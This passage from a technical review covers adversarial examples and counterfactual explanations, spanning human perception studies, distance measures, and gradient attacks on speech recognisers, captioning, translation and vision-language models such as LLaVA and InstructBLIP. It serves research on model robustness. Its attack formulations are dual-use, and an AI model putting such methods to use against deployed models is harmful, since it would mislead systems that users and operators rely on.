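The main objection to these explanations is that the nearest input across the boundary may describe a person who could not exist, or a change nobody could make. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. When they used ordinary Euclidean distance, the explanation raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 to get an average prediction. Dividing each change by the feature's typical variation gave a more sensible result,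 a higher exam score.

Even a change the person could make may fool the model without improving the person's prospects. Freiesleben describes an applicant who gets the loan by falsely reporting two extra pets. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. An adversarial example must get a wrong answer, but it only has to be close to the original, not the closest such input. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

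By this definition, the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a counterfactual because it looks for the closest input without checking the true label. The attack's errors matter more when its result is used as an explanation. If a higher salary alone would change the decision but the search also changes the applicant's gender, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision.

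Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to whether the features mean something to people, as a salary does to an applicant and a single pixel does not. Freiesleben objects that researchers have made adversarial examples from tabular data with meaningful features, and understandable counterfactuals from images.

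### Checking whether a change only fools the model

Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, tried to filter out changes that only fool the model. Their search changes only features that a person can control. It measures the effort a change requires in practical units, such as years of education, and aims for a chosen probability, such as an 80% chance of repaying a loan.

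A second network, the verifier, then compares the original and altered inputs and estimates the probability that they belong to the same class. The classifier's outputs also imply such a probability. Suppose the classifier gives an applicant a 20% chance of repaying before the change and 90% after it. The implied probability of the same class is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the verifier's estimate is 0.8, the two estimates differ widely and the method rejects the change. The researchers set the cut-off so that the method would wrongly reject about 10% of real pairs from different classes.

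The table gives the percentage of people each method moved close enough to the target, before and after verification, at the highest cost reported for each data set. DiCE, a popular method, offers several different counterfactuals.

| Method | Income | Passing the bar exam | Diabetes | Loan repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedbaum and colleagues | 81 → 67 | 100 → 100 | 98 → 62 | 100 → 85 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 78 → 45 | 99 → 95 | 64 → 35 | 81 → 58 |
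| DiCE | 78 → 59 | 100 → 98 | 71 → 47 | 77 → 58 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.5 → 0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 31 → 0 |

The verifier rejected every successful Carlini and Wagner solution. It also rejected many ordinary counterfactuals, and on the income data the drop from 78% to 45% is much larger than a 10% error rate would explain.

However, the comparison puts the attack at a disadvantage. Friedbaum and colleagues note that the attack moves an input just barely inside the target class, where that class has a probability of about 50%. The target on the income data was 90%. By their measure, an input on the boundary is 0.51 from that target, just over the limit of 0.5. Setting κ to about 2.2 would have made the attack aim for 90%. The attack could also give features impossible values, so the verifier may have rejected some solutions because they looked strange.

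The verifier can't confirm that a change would work in real life, because it is trained on the same records as the classifier and nobody observed the outcomes of such changes. On the loan data, the new method moved 73% of applicants close enough to the target at no cost by closing empty accounts, and 58% remained after verification. Closing an empty account seems unlikely to help anyone repay a loan.

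### A bad recommendation can still describe the model

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still be useless to the applicant. Freiesleben distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the real process it represents. The model would have accepted the applicant if her salary had been €5,000 higher. But by the time she earns that much, she may be five years older, and the model may reject her because of her age.

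Impossible changes can be the most informative. For two of the five students in the law school example, Wachter and colleagues found that the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was a higher exam score and being white. No student can make that change, but it shows that the predictions depended on race. A search that held race fixed would have missed this. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

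The same reply applies to images. A perturbation that contains a non-robust feature may mean nothing to a person, but the network does respond to it. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, cites an argument that faithfulness to the model should come before plausibility.

This defence is stronger for developers and auditors than for applicants. It also assumes that the search found the closest input, or at least came near it.

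### Keeping the change realistic

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, state the usual remedy as an extra condition:

minimise d(x, x′) such that the model answers t and p(x′ | t) ≥ ε,

where p(x′ | t) measures how likely the input is among real members of class t. Without that condition, they note, the solution is an adversarial example.

For loan applications, designers can fix some features and limit how much others change. Some limits depend on other features. For example, a person who gains a degree must also get older. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that very few methods prioritize plausibility, and that DiCE and other well-known methods do not handle conditional limits.

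Nobody can write down p(x′ | t) for photographs, so researchers use generative models. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step. DiME adds noise to the photograph and then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. ACE starts with an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to turn the perturbation into a visible, meaningful change.

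*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps DiME's loss, which resembles the Carlini and Wagner objective. One term pushes the image towards the target class, and two others keep it similar to the original. The method tries weights of 8, 10 and 15 on the first term. At each step, it edits only the regions where the classifier's gradient is largest, about 5% of the image when adding or removing a smile. It runs more than 30 times faster than the baseline.

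Later methods in 2026 changed the procedure further. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* lets users switch named concepts on and off, and does not rely on a separate classifier that works on noisy images. *FiRe* replaces editing during denoising with repeated refinement from fixed noise, so the classifier receives clean images. CounterFlow trains a network to transform an image directly into one of the target class. Sevellec and colleagues train the network on pairs of similar images from different classes, and on MNIST it preserves the slant and thickness of the strokes.

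Realism can make an explanation less faithful to the network. If an imperceptible perturbation changes the network's answer, adding a smile is a larger change than necessary. CounterFlow learns how similar images in two classes differ, so it may also change details that the classifier ignores. The tests of MaskDiME measure whether the answer changes, whether the image looks real and how similar it remains to the original, but not how much larger the change is than necessary.

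*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead of the search for counterfactuals. During training, it generates counterfactuals by gradient descent and penalises the model when the finished counterfactuals differ from real examples of the target class. It also reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. It aims for a model whose counterfactuals are plausible without a separate generator.

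## Experiments with human observers

The people who look at an image determine whether a change to it is visible, plausible or misleading. A perturbation that changes a network's answer from "dog" to "cat" reveals a difference between the network and people only if people respond differently from the network. A person who still answers "dog" may find the picture slightly more cat-like, so an experiment has to be sensitive enough to detect a small shift.

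In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that if adversarial examples were defined by disagreement with human judgement, nobody could make one for humans. They instead count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people give the unaltered photograph.

### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a brain, so they relied on adversarial images transferring from networks to people. They added a layer to some of their ten ImageNet networks that blurs the edges of the picture as the eye does, then attacked all ten at once with the iterative gradient sign method. They kept only images that fooled all ten. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the Carlini and Wagner L∞ attack had needed 1 to 1.5 levels on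 ImageNet.

Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a series of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which preserved their texture and contrast but misaligned them with the image.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reprinted the experiment and reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or 0.66 standard deviations. The same attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make the images.

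People might have made more mistakes simply because the perturbations hid useful details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which both answers were wrong and the perturbations were even larger, at 40 levels. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", for example, and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of classes, they chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the perturbations pushed them towards a particular answer.

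Hidden details may still explain part of the first result. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack's perturbations and 8.9% with the control.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, one perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". Their task was to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks and the more truck-like copy in others. The bias in their choices changed direction with the question, so a general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not explain it.

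At 2 levels, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was only 0.18 standard deviations, but it was statistically reliable. Across all four sizes, people's choices were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, also found a bias in the direction of the attack.

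A change of 2 levels is close to the size of a Carlini and Wagner perturbation. Their L2 attack typically changed ImageNet photographs by about half a level for a random target class. But Veerabadran and colleagues used the iterative gradient sign method against six networks at once, and made the perturbations withstand rotation, scaling and shifting. These probably contain more general patterns than the smallest perturbation that fools a single network, so the 52% figure may not apply to Carlini and Wagner's examples.

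These results show that people are slightly sensitive to perturbations that fool networks, but not that people and networks use the same features. A perturbation that fools six networks may contain many patterns, and people could respond to one of them while the networks respond mostly to others. The images that biased a separate network most were only slightly more likely to bias people, with rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments.

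Edges may be one of the patterns people notice. Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 people to choose between perturbations made for vision transformers and for convolutional networks. The transformer versions contained more edges, and people reliably judged them to be more like the target class. However, the difference in edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16).

### Guessing the network's answer

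Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could predict a network's mistakes. In most of their eight online experiments, people learned that a machine had given surprising answers and tried to guess them at their own pace. The experiments involved 1,800 people in total. Many of the images were patterns generated from scratch, such as a golden blob that a network labels "bagel", rather than altered photographs.

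The table gives average agreement with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated these averages from the original data for their 2020 paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images | Number of choices | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 62% | 50% |
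| Patterns, with every label in the set | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Images resembling television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits altered by JSMA | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects with altered textures | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The digits are the closest match to Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, and agreement on them was only 5 percentage points above chance. JSMA had altered up to 14% of the pixels in those digits, far more than the Carlini and Wagner attack usually needs to change.

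Zhou and Firestone instead emphasised the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was about 90% in the experiments with 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues object that a person had to match the network on only 2 of 48 images to be counted, and that about 45% of blindfolded people would be counted by this measure. None of the 335 people in those experiments agreed with the network on even half of the images.

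People's agreement with the network also depended on which wrong answers were available. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterns with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 50% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, one pattern contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The researchers had picked these labels because they were tempting, so the test's design partly explains the low score. Even so, the network was more than 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available. In another experiment, people did no better than chance on new static-like images made with a gradient attack.

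Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without mistaking it for one, whereas a classifier must always pick a label. They doubt that people could decipher tiny changes spread over a whole photograph, but attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens rather than to how people recognise objects. Some published perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because the same algorithm produced some patterns that people could decipher and others they could not.

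### Distance and visible similarity

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small L0, L2 or L∞ distance means that two images look alike. They divided 399 people into groups, and each group labelled one kind of image: unaltered images, ordinary adversarial examples, or images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well as the network. They used networks that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained.

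For L0, one of the researchers edited MNIST digits by hand. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and steered them towards low scores on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity. The last three columns show how often people gave the correct original label.

| Distance | Size of change | Carlini and Wagner average, ordinary network | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
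|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 35–38 pixels on average | 16 pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 0.33 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.013 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People therefore read either almost all or almost none of the digits correctly with similar numbers of altered pixels. But all the changes were larger than the Carlini and Wagner attacks need on ordinary networks, and the L2 change was about 18 times larger. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

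Two images can also look alike when the distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues show small CIFAR-10 photographs that look almost the same after a slight shift or rotation, although at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values have changed and the L2 distance is at least 15.83. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST digit that is closer in L0, L1 and L2 to digits of other classes than to noisy copies of itself.

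An attack's distance is useful for comparing how far two networks' decision boundaries lie from the same images, but it is much less reliable for judging which of two altered images looks more like the original. Elsayed and colleagues noticed, for example, that a small numerical change can be more visible in a dark part of an image.

The L1 distance has the same weakness. Shirian and colleagues limited how much L1 attacks could change any single value. With suitable limits, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. The L1 distance alone therefore doesn't distinguish a few bright specks from a faint change over a wide area.

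Measures designed to reflect human vision can fail too. In one of Sharif and colleagues' examples, SSIM gave a higher similarity score to pictures of two different animals (0.89) than to a picture and its noisy copy (0.77). Shirian and colleagues used two learned measures, LPIPS and DISTS, but caution that a lower score doesn't prove the change is invisible to people.

### Perturbations that people can recognise

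Adversarial training changes what the perturbations look like. On CIFAR-10, as the permitted change grows, an attack on an adversarially trained network can gradually turn a bird into a recognisable ship. The same attack on an ordinary network can rely on non-robust features, and leaves an image that still looks like a bird with added noise.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) compared human observers with a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8 levels, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under attack. The human accuracies on these images work out to an average of about 64%. All three people did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals.

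Of the images, 727 were classed as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people could correctly label every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that accuracy under adversarial training would level off near the same figure, however much computation was used. They conclude that part of the remaining gap comes from attacks that change what the image shows. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on three raters from the research team, who labeled very small pictures. The images were also made to fool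 the network, so an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further.

Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The team looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them was bound to raise its accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, in which small L2 perturbations fooled people on larger ImageNet photographs. People were easier to fool when the attacked network had first been made robust, and extra time did not always help them.

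### How far robust networks remain from people

Perturbations that people recognise do not mean that a robust network sees as people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared natural photographs of a class with all the images to which a network gives at least a 90% probability of belonging to that class. They estimated the number of independent directions in which each collection varies. One of their measures is

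(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, had similarly high dimensions for meaningful descriptions and for a string of random letters. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, but even the best had dimensions far above that of natural photographs. Only their lowest-dimensional classes began to match human perception.

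Salvatore and colleagues used natural photographs to represent human perception, but people can also recognise a cat in a drawing or a noisy photograph. The images people would call cats are therefore much more varied than the photographs in a data set.

The method may also account for part of the link with robustness. The researchers collected images for each class by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence in that class was high enough. A fragile network may need only a slight change to the noise, so the collected images remain noisy and vary in almost every direction. A high dimension might then partly measure how easily the network is fooled.

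## Speech, text and vision-language models

A speech recogniser returns a whole sentence instead of one label. A translator takes in words, which can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and a vision-language model answers questions about a picture in free text. To attack such models, researchers have still minimised a distance plus a penalty, but they have replaced the distance, the penalty or both.

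### Speech

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a network that transcribes recordings. DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a sequence of symbols into text, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb".

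Different rows can produce the same phrase, so the phrase's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those rows. Suppose a recording has two frames. The probability of "a" is 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the blank gets the rest. The phrase "a" can come from a, a (0.30), from a, blank (0.30) or from blank, a (0.20), which add up to 0.80. The negative logarithm of this sum is the CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification), which is also the loss used in training. The attack solves

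minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) such that δ is no louder than τ,

where t is the target phrase. It lowers τ after each success and stops when it can't find another solution, much as the L∞ attack on images does.

Loudness here means the perturbation's peak in decibels, relative to the recording's peak. It is L∞ distance on a logarithmic scale, so at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is one tenth as high as the recording's, and at −40 dB it is one hundredth as high.

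Carlini and Wagner gave each of 100 recordings ten random wrong transcriptions as targets. The attack produced the exact target phrase every time. The noise it added averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, with 95% of results between −45 and −15 dB. Carlini and Wagner compare the average with the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, but report no listening test.

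| Task | Average loudness | Perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Random target phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Random target phrase, margin loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Music transcribed as speech | −20 dB | 10% |
| 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech transcribed as silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The margin loss in the second row adapts the logit loss from the image attacks. If DeepSpeech already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still rewards the attack for making the A more certain. The margin loss has one term per frame, which falls to zero once the target symbol has the highest score. The printed formula has its sign reversed, so it would penalise frames where the target symbol already scores highest. The margin loss requires an assignment of symbols to frames, so the attack first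 finds a solution with the CTC loss, then uses that solution's assignment and continues from it. The attack also gives each frame its own penalty weight, because some letters are harder to produce than others.

The improvement from −31 to −38 dB more than halves the perturbation's peak, but the loss may not account for all of it. The second attack searches for longer and has more penalty weights to adjust. Its task is also easier, because its examples reliably fool only a decoder that takes the most probable symbol in each frame. Against a decoder that compares many possible symbol sequences, the transcription often only resembles the target.

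Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer recordings were easier to attack. This may be because removing sounds takes a smaller change than creating them, as the silence result suggests, and a longer recording contains more sounds to keep or remove.

The fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase wrongly, but not make it output a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner followed the loss in the direction of that single step and found that it fell quickly at first, then levelled off far above the value needed for the chosen phrase. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial images to the near-linearity of networks, and this result limits how far that explanation extends to speech.

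The adversarial recordings closest to the originals were also fragile. A little random noise stopped the network from transcribing the target phrase, and none of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker. Making them withstand noise made the perturbation about 10 dB louder, and making them withstand MP3 compression made it about 15 dB louder.

### Captions, one word at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, attacked Show-and-Tell, which writes captions for photographs. An Inception v3 network processes the photograph, and a second network then writes the caption word by word. At each position, it computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, given the photograph and the words so far. Their attack, Show-and-Fool, adds up the margins:

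Σₜ max( maxₖ≠ₛₜ Zₜ(k) − Zₜ(sₜ), −κ )

Here sₜ is the target word at position t, and Zₜ(k) is the logit of word k at that position. The attack feeds in the earlier words of the target caption, so it can work on every position at once. A target word whose logit already exceeds all others by κ adds nothing to the gradient. The rest of the attack, including the tanh change of variables, Adam and the search for c, is almost unchanged from the L2 attack on images.

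A second version only requires certain keywords to appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword, the attack uses the position with the smallest loss. It ignores positions already occupied by another keyword, so that two keywords aren't assigned to the same one.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 photographs, and repeated the tests with the target's log-probability as the loss.

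| Target | Logit loss: success | Logit loss: average L2 | Log-probability: success | Log-probability: average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

The log-probability loss produced perturbations 14% to 19% smaller than the logit loss did. Some of that gap probably comes from κ, which was 1 for the logit loss and has no counterpart in the log-probability loss. Chen and colleagues still recommend the logit loss because it also works on models whose softmax gradients vanish.

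They argue that captioning is inherently harder to attack than classification, since the number of possible captions is almost infinite. The distances don't support this very well. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so their L2 distance of 2.213 corresponds to about 1.11 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The original L2 attack needed 0.96 on Inception v3 for a random ImageNet class. Forcing a whole sentence therefore took only slightly more change than forcing one label out of a thousand, although the settings and photographs differed. The target sentences were also captions that Show-and-Tell had written for other photographs, so it could easily produce them.

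The table also shows that the search did not always find the smallest perturbation for three keywords. The keywords came from captions of the same kind, and a perturbation that produces a whole caption also produces any three keywords in it. The smallest perturbation for three keywords should therefore be no larger on average than the smallest for a caption, but the attack's perturbations averaged 2.626 for keywords and 2.213 for captions.

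Attacking the image classifier alone worked poorly. The Carlini and Wagner attack made Inception v3 misclassify all 800 photographs as the chosen class, but only 22.4% of the captions mentioned that class, even counting broader terms such as "food" for broccoli. The caption generator receives the image network's internal features and not its class label, so changing the label need not change the caption. This result is not evidence that the image network is robust, because Show-and-Fool alters only the photograph, and all of its effects pass through that network.

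*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) extends the method to partial captions by treating the unspecified words as hidden variables. Show-and-Fool's keyword version, by contrast, can't control where a keyword appears.

### Words can't change slightly

A translation model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. A gradient shows how to shift those numbers, but only points that belong to real words are valid inputs. Suppose the original word lies at (0, 0) and its neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the search ends at (0.3, 0.3), the nearest word is still the original, so replacing the point with the nearest word undoes the attack. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels causes the same problem in images, but the shifts are much smaller and adjusting single pixels can repair the attack.

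In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried to force chosen keywords into the summaries that a network wrote. When they rounded the embeddings to real words only at the end of the search, all 100 attempts failed. The method that worked moves each embedding to the nearest real word after every step. It also replaces squared L2 distance with the sum of the lengths of the changes to each word, which leaves most words untouched, much as an L1 penalty leaves most pixels untouched. Another penalty keeps the search close to real words.

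The keyword loss is the same as in Show-and-Fool. A second loss applies the untargeted margin at every position, so that each output word differs from the original word there. The models below summarize news sentences averaging 30 words and translate English sentences averaging 11.5 words into German.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
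| Different word at every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

An output can differ at every position and still mean much the same thing, so the result in the first row is less dramatic than it sounds. In one successful attack, the summary still mentioned flooding and a river.

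Many of the changes also alter the sentence's meaning. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages in North Korea, the attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source sentence, so a summary mentioning the police was partly correct. Cheng and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to check whether meaning was preserved, and its output changed for only 2.2% of sentences. But replacing "Korea" with "detectives" can change a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment.

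They conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers because their inputs are discrete and their possible outputs almost unlimited. The speech and captioning attacks count against the second reason, since they produced exact sentences nearly every time. The first reason is more convincing, although some of the apparent robustness may only reflect how hard it is to search among words.

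### Recent tests of vision-language models

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with a question. A small network connects the two. Gradients can pass from the answer back to the pixels, so an attack on the picture again has a continuous input. The studies below mostly use only part of the Carlini and Wagner attack, or a different attack, and they usually report accuracy instead of distance.

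In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs. They used untargeted PGD with 5 to 30 steps and left the Carlini and Wagner attack to future work. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| L∞ budget, in brightness levels | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
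|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The attack was almost certainly too weak to measure robustness. A budget of 255 lets it replace the photograph with any other image, yet LLaVA answered half the questions correctly. LLaVA could guess some answers from the question alone, but a good attack should be able to find a misleading image. Llama's accuracy also rose between budgets of 8 and 128, although sampling error may explain some of that. The loss may be one cause of the attack's weakness, because as printed it depends on the image and the question but not on the correct answer. If the code uses the same loss, the search doesn't directly optimize for a wrong answer.

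Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama is more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by fewer points at large budgets. At a budget of 8, however, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 10%. Llama's starting accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of how the researchers set up the model.

Stronger attacks have produced very different results. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 with APGD and a combination of attacks, at budgets of up to 8 levels. Performance with the ordinary image encoder fell to nearly zero. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) says that attacks on visual question answering have not yet performed satisfactorily, even with full access to the model. The near-zero scores suggest that those attacks fell short more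 because they were weak than because the models were robust.

In *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used an attack that they call Carlini and Wagner's on InstructBLIP, another vision-language model. The model's score on 1,000 questions fell from 75.95 to 24.88. The attack maximises the model's own loss minus c times the L2 distance, with c fixed at 0.005 and only 50 steps. It has no logit margin and no search for c, so it doesn't stop once the answer is wrong. The drop in score shows that InstructBLIP is fragile, but the paper gives no distances for this experiment, and a full search might have caused the same errors with smaller changes.

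Work on CLIP uses the name "Carlini and Wagner attack" for another method. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", and the similarity scores serve as logits. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the margin loss directly to these scores, but with a fixed L∞ budget that lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness level. It reports accuracy on eight data sets but no distances.

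In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) used the L2 attack to measure distances, but only on small image classifiers. They studied a design that computes two sets of attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes, and subtracts λ times the second set from the first. The subtraction should remove noise, but it can also make the result more sensitive. If both sets have gradients of length 1 and λ is 0.8, the difference has a gradient of length 0.2 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions.

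With one layer, this design was easier to fool than ordinary attention. Adding layers made PGD less successful at a budget of one level, but at four levels it succeeded most of the time at every depth. Under the L2 attack, deeper networks needed larger perturbations before every attack succeeded, which helps to reconcile these results. Depth seems to move the boundary only slightly outwards. Takahashi and colleagues don't give the L2 attack's settings, so their distances are hard to compare with those from other studies.

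They also offer a proof that deep networks of this kind overtake ordinary ones, but it fails because it relies on finding a depth D at which aᴰ = bᴰ for two fixed positive numbers a and b. No such depth exists unless a and b are equal, so the case for depth rests on the experiments.

### Image encoder or language model?

The best evidence points to the image encoder as the source of the weakness. Malik and colleagues built LLaVA models around encoders that had been adversarially trained on huge sets of images and text. These encoders raised question-answering accuracy under attack by an average of 11.7% compared with encoders trained to stay close to the original CLIP. The researchers also adversarially trained LLaVA itself, adjusting the connecting network and the language model. This raised accuracy under attack by a further 4.3% when the encoder was robust, but with an ordinary encoder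 it made the model worse both with and without an attack, so the later parts of the model apparently can't make up for fragile image features.

Fox and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues in which neither a larger language model nor higher image resolution improved robustness.

Malik and colleagues also found that randomly transforming the image before the model processes it restored much of the lost performance. They take this as a sign that the perturbation acts on the image features. This is weak evidence, because changing the image also changes the input to every later part of the model. The attacker in this test also didn't know about the transformations, and attackers have defeated similar defences of image classifiers by averaging gradients over random transformations.

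Zhang and colleagues found that the attack changed which parts of the image the language model attended to when it produced the first word of its answer. When they altered the attacked images to bring this attention back towards its original pattern, the score rose from 24.88 to as much as 45.89. Attention therefore seems to be involved in the errors, but the language model may be responding normally to misleading vectors from the encoder.

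*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that trivial edits to a search query, such as changes in punctuation or capitalization, can disproportionately affect which results CLIP ranks highest. Because these are everyday edits rather than worst-case ones, their effects can't be compared directly with those of adversarial images.

A minimum-norm attack could more clearly separate the encoder's fragility from the language model's. Researchers could find the smallest change to the encoder's output vectors that alters the answer, then measure how far a tiny change to the pixels moves those vectors. The language model is fragile if the answer changes when the vectors barely move, and the encoder is fragile if the tiny pixel change moves them a long way.
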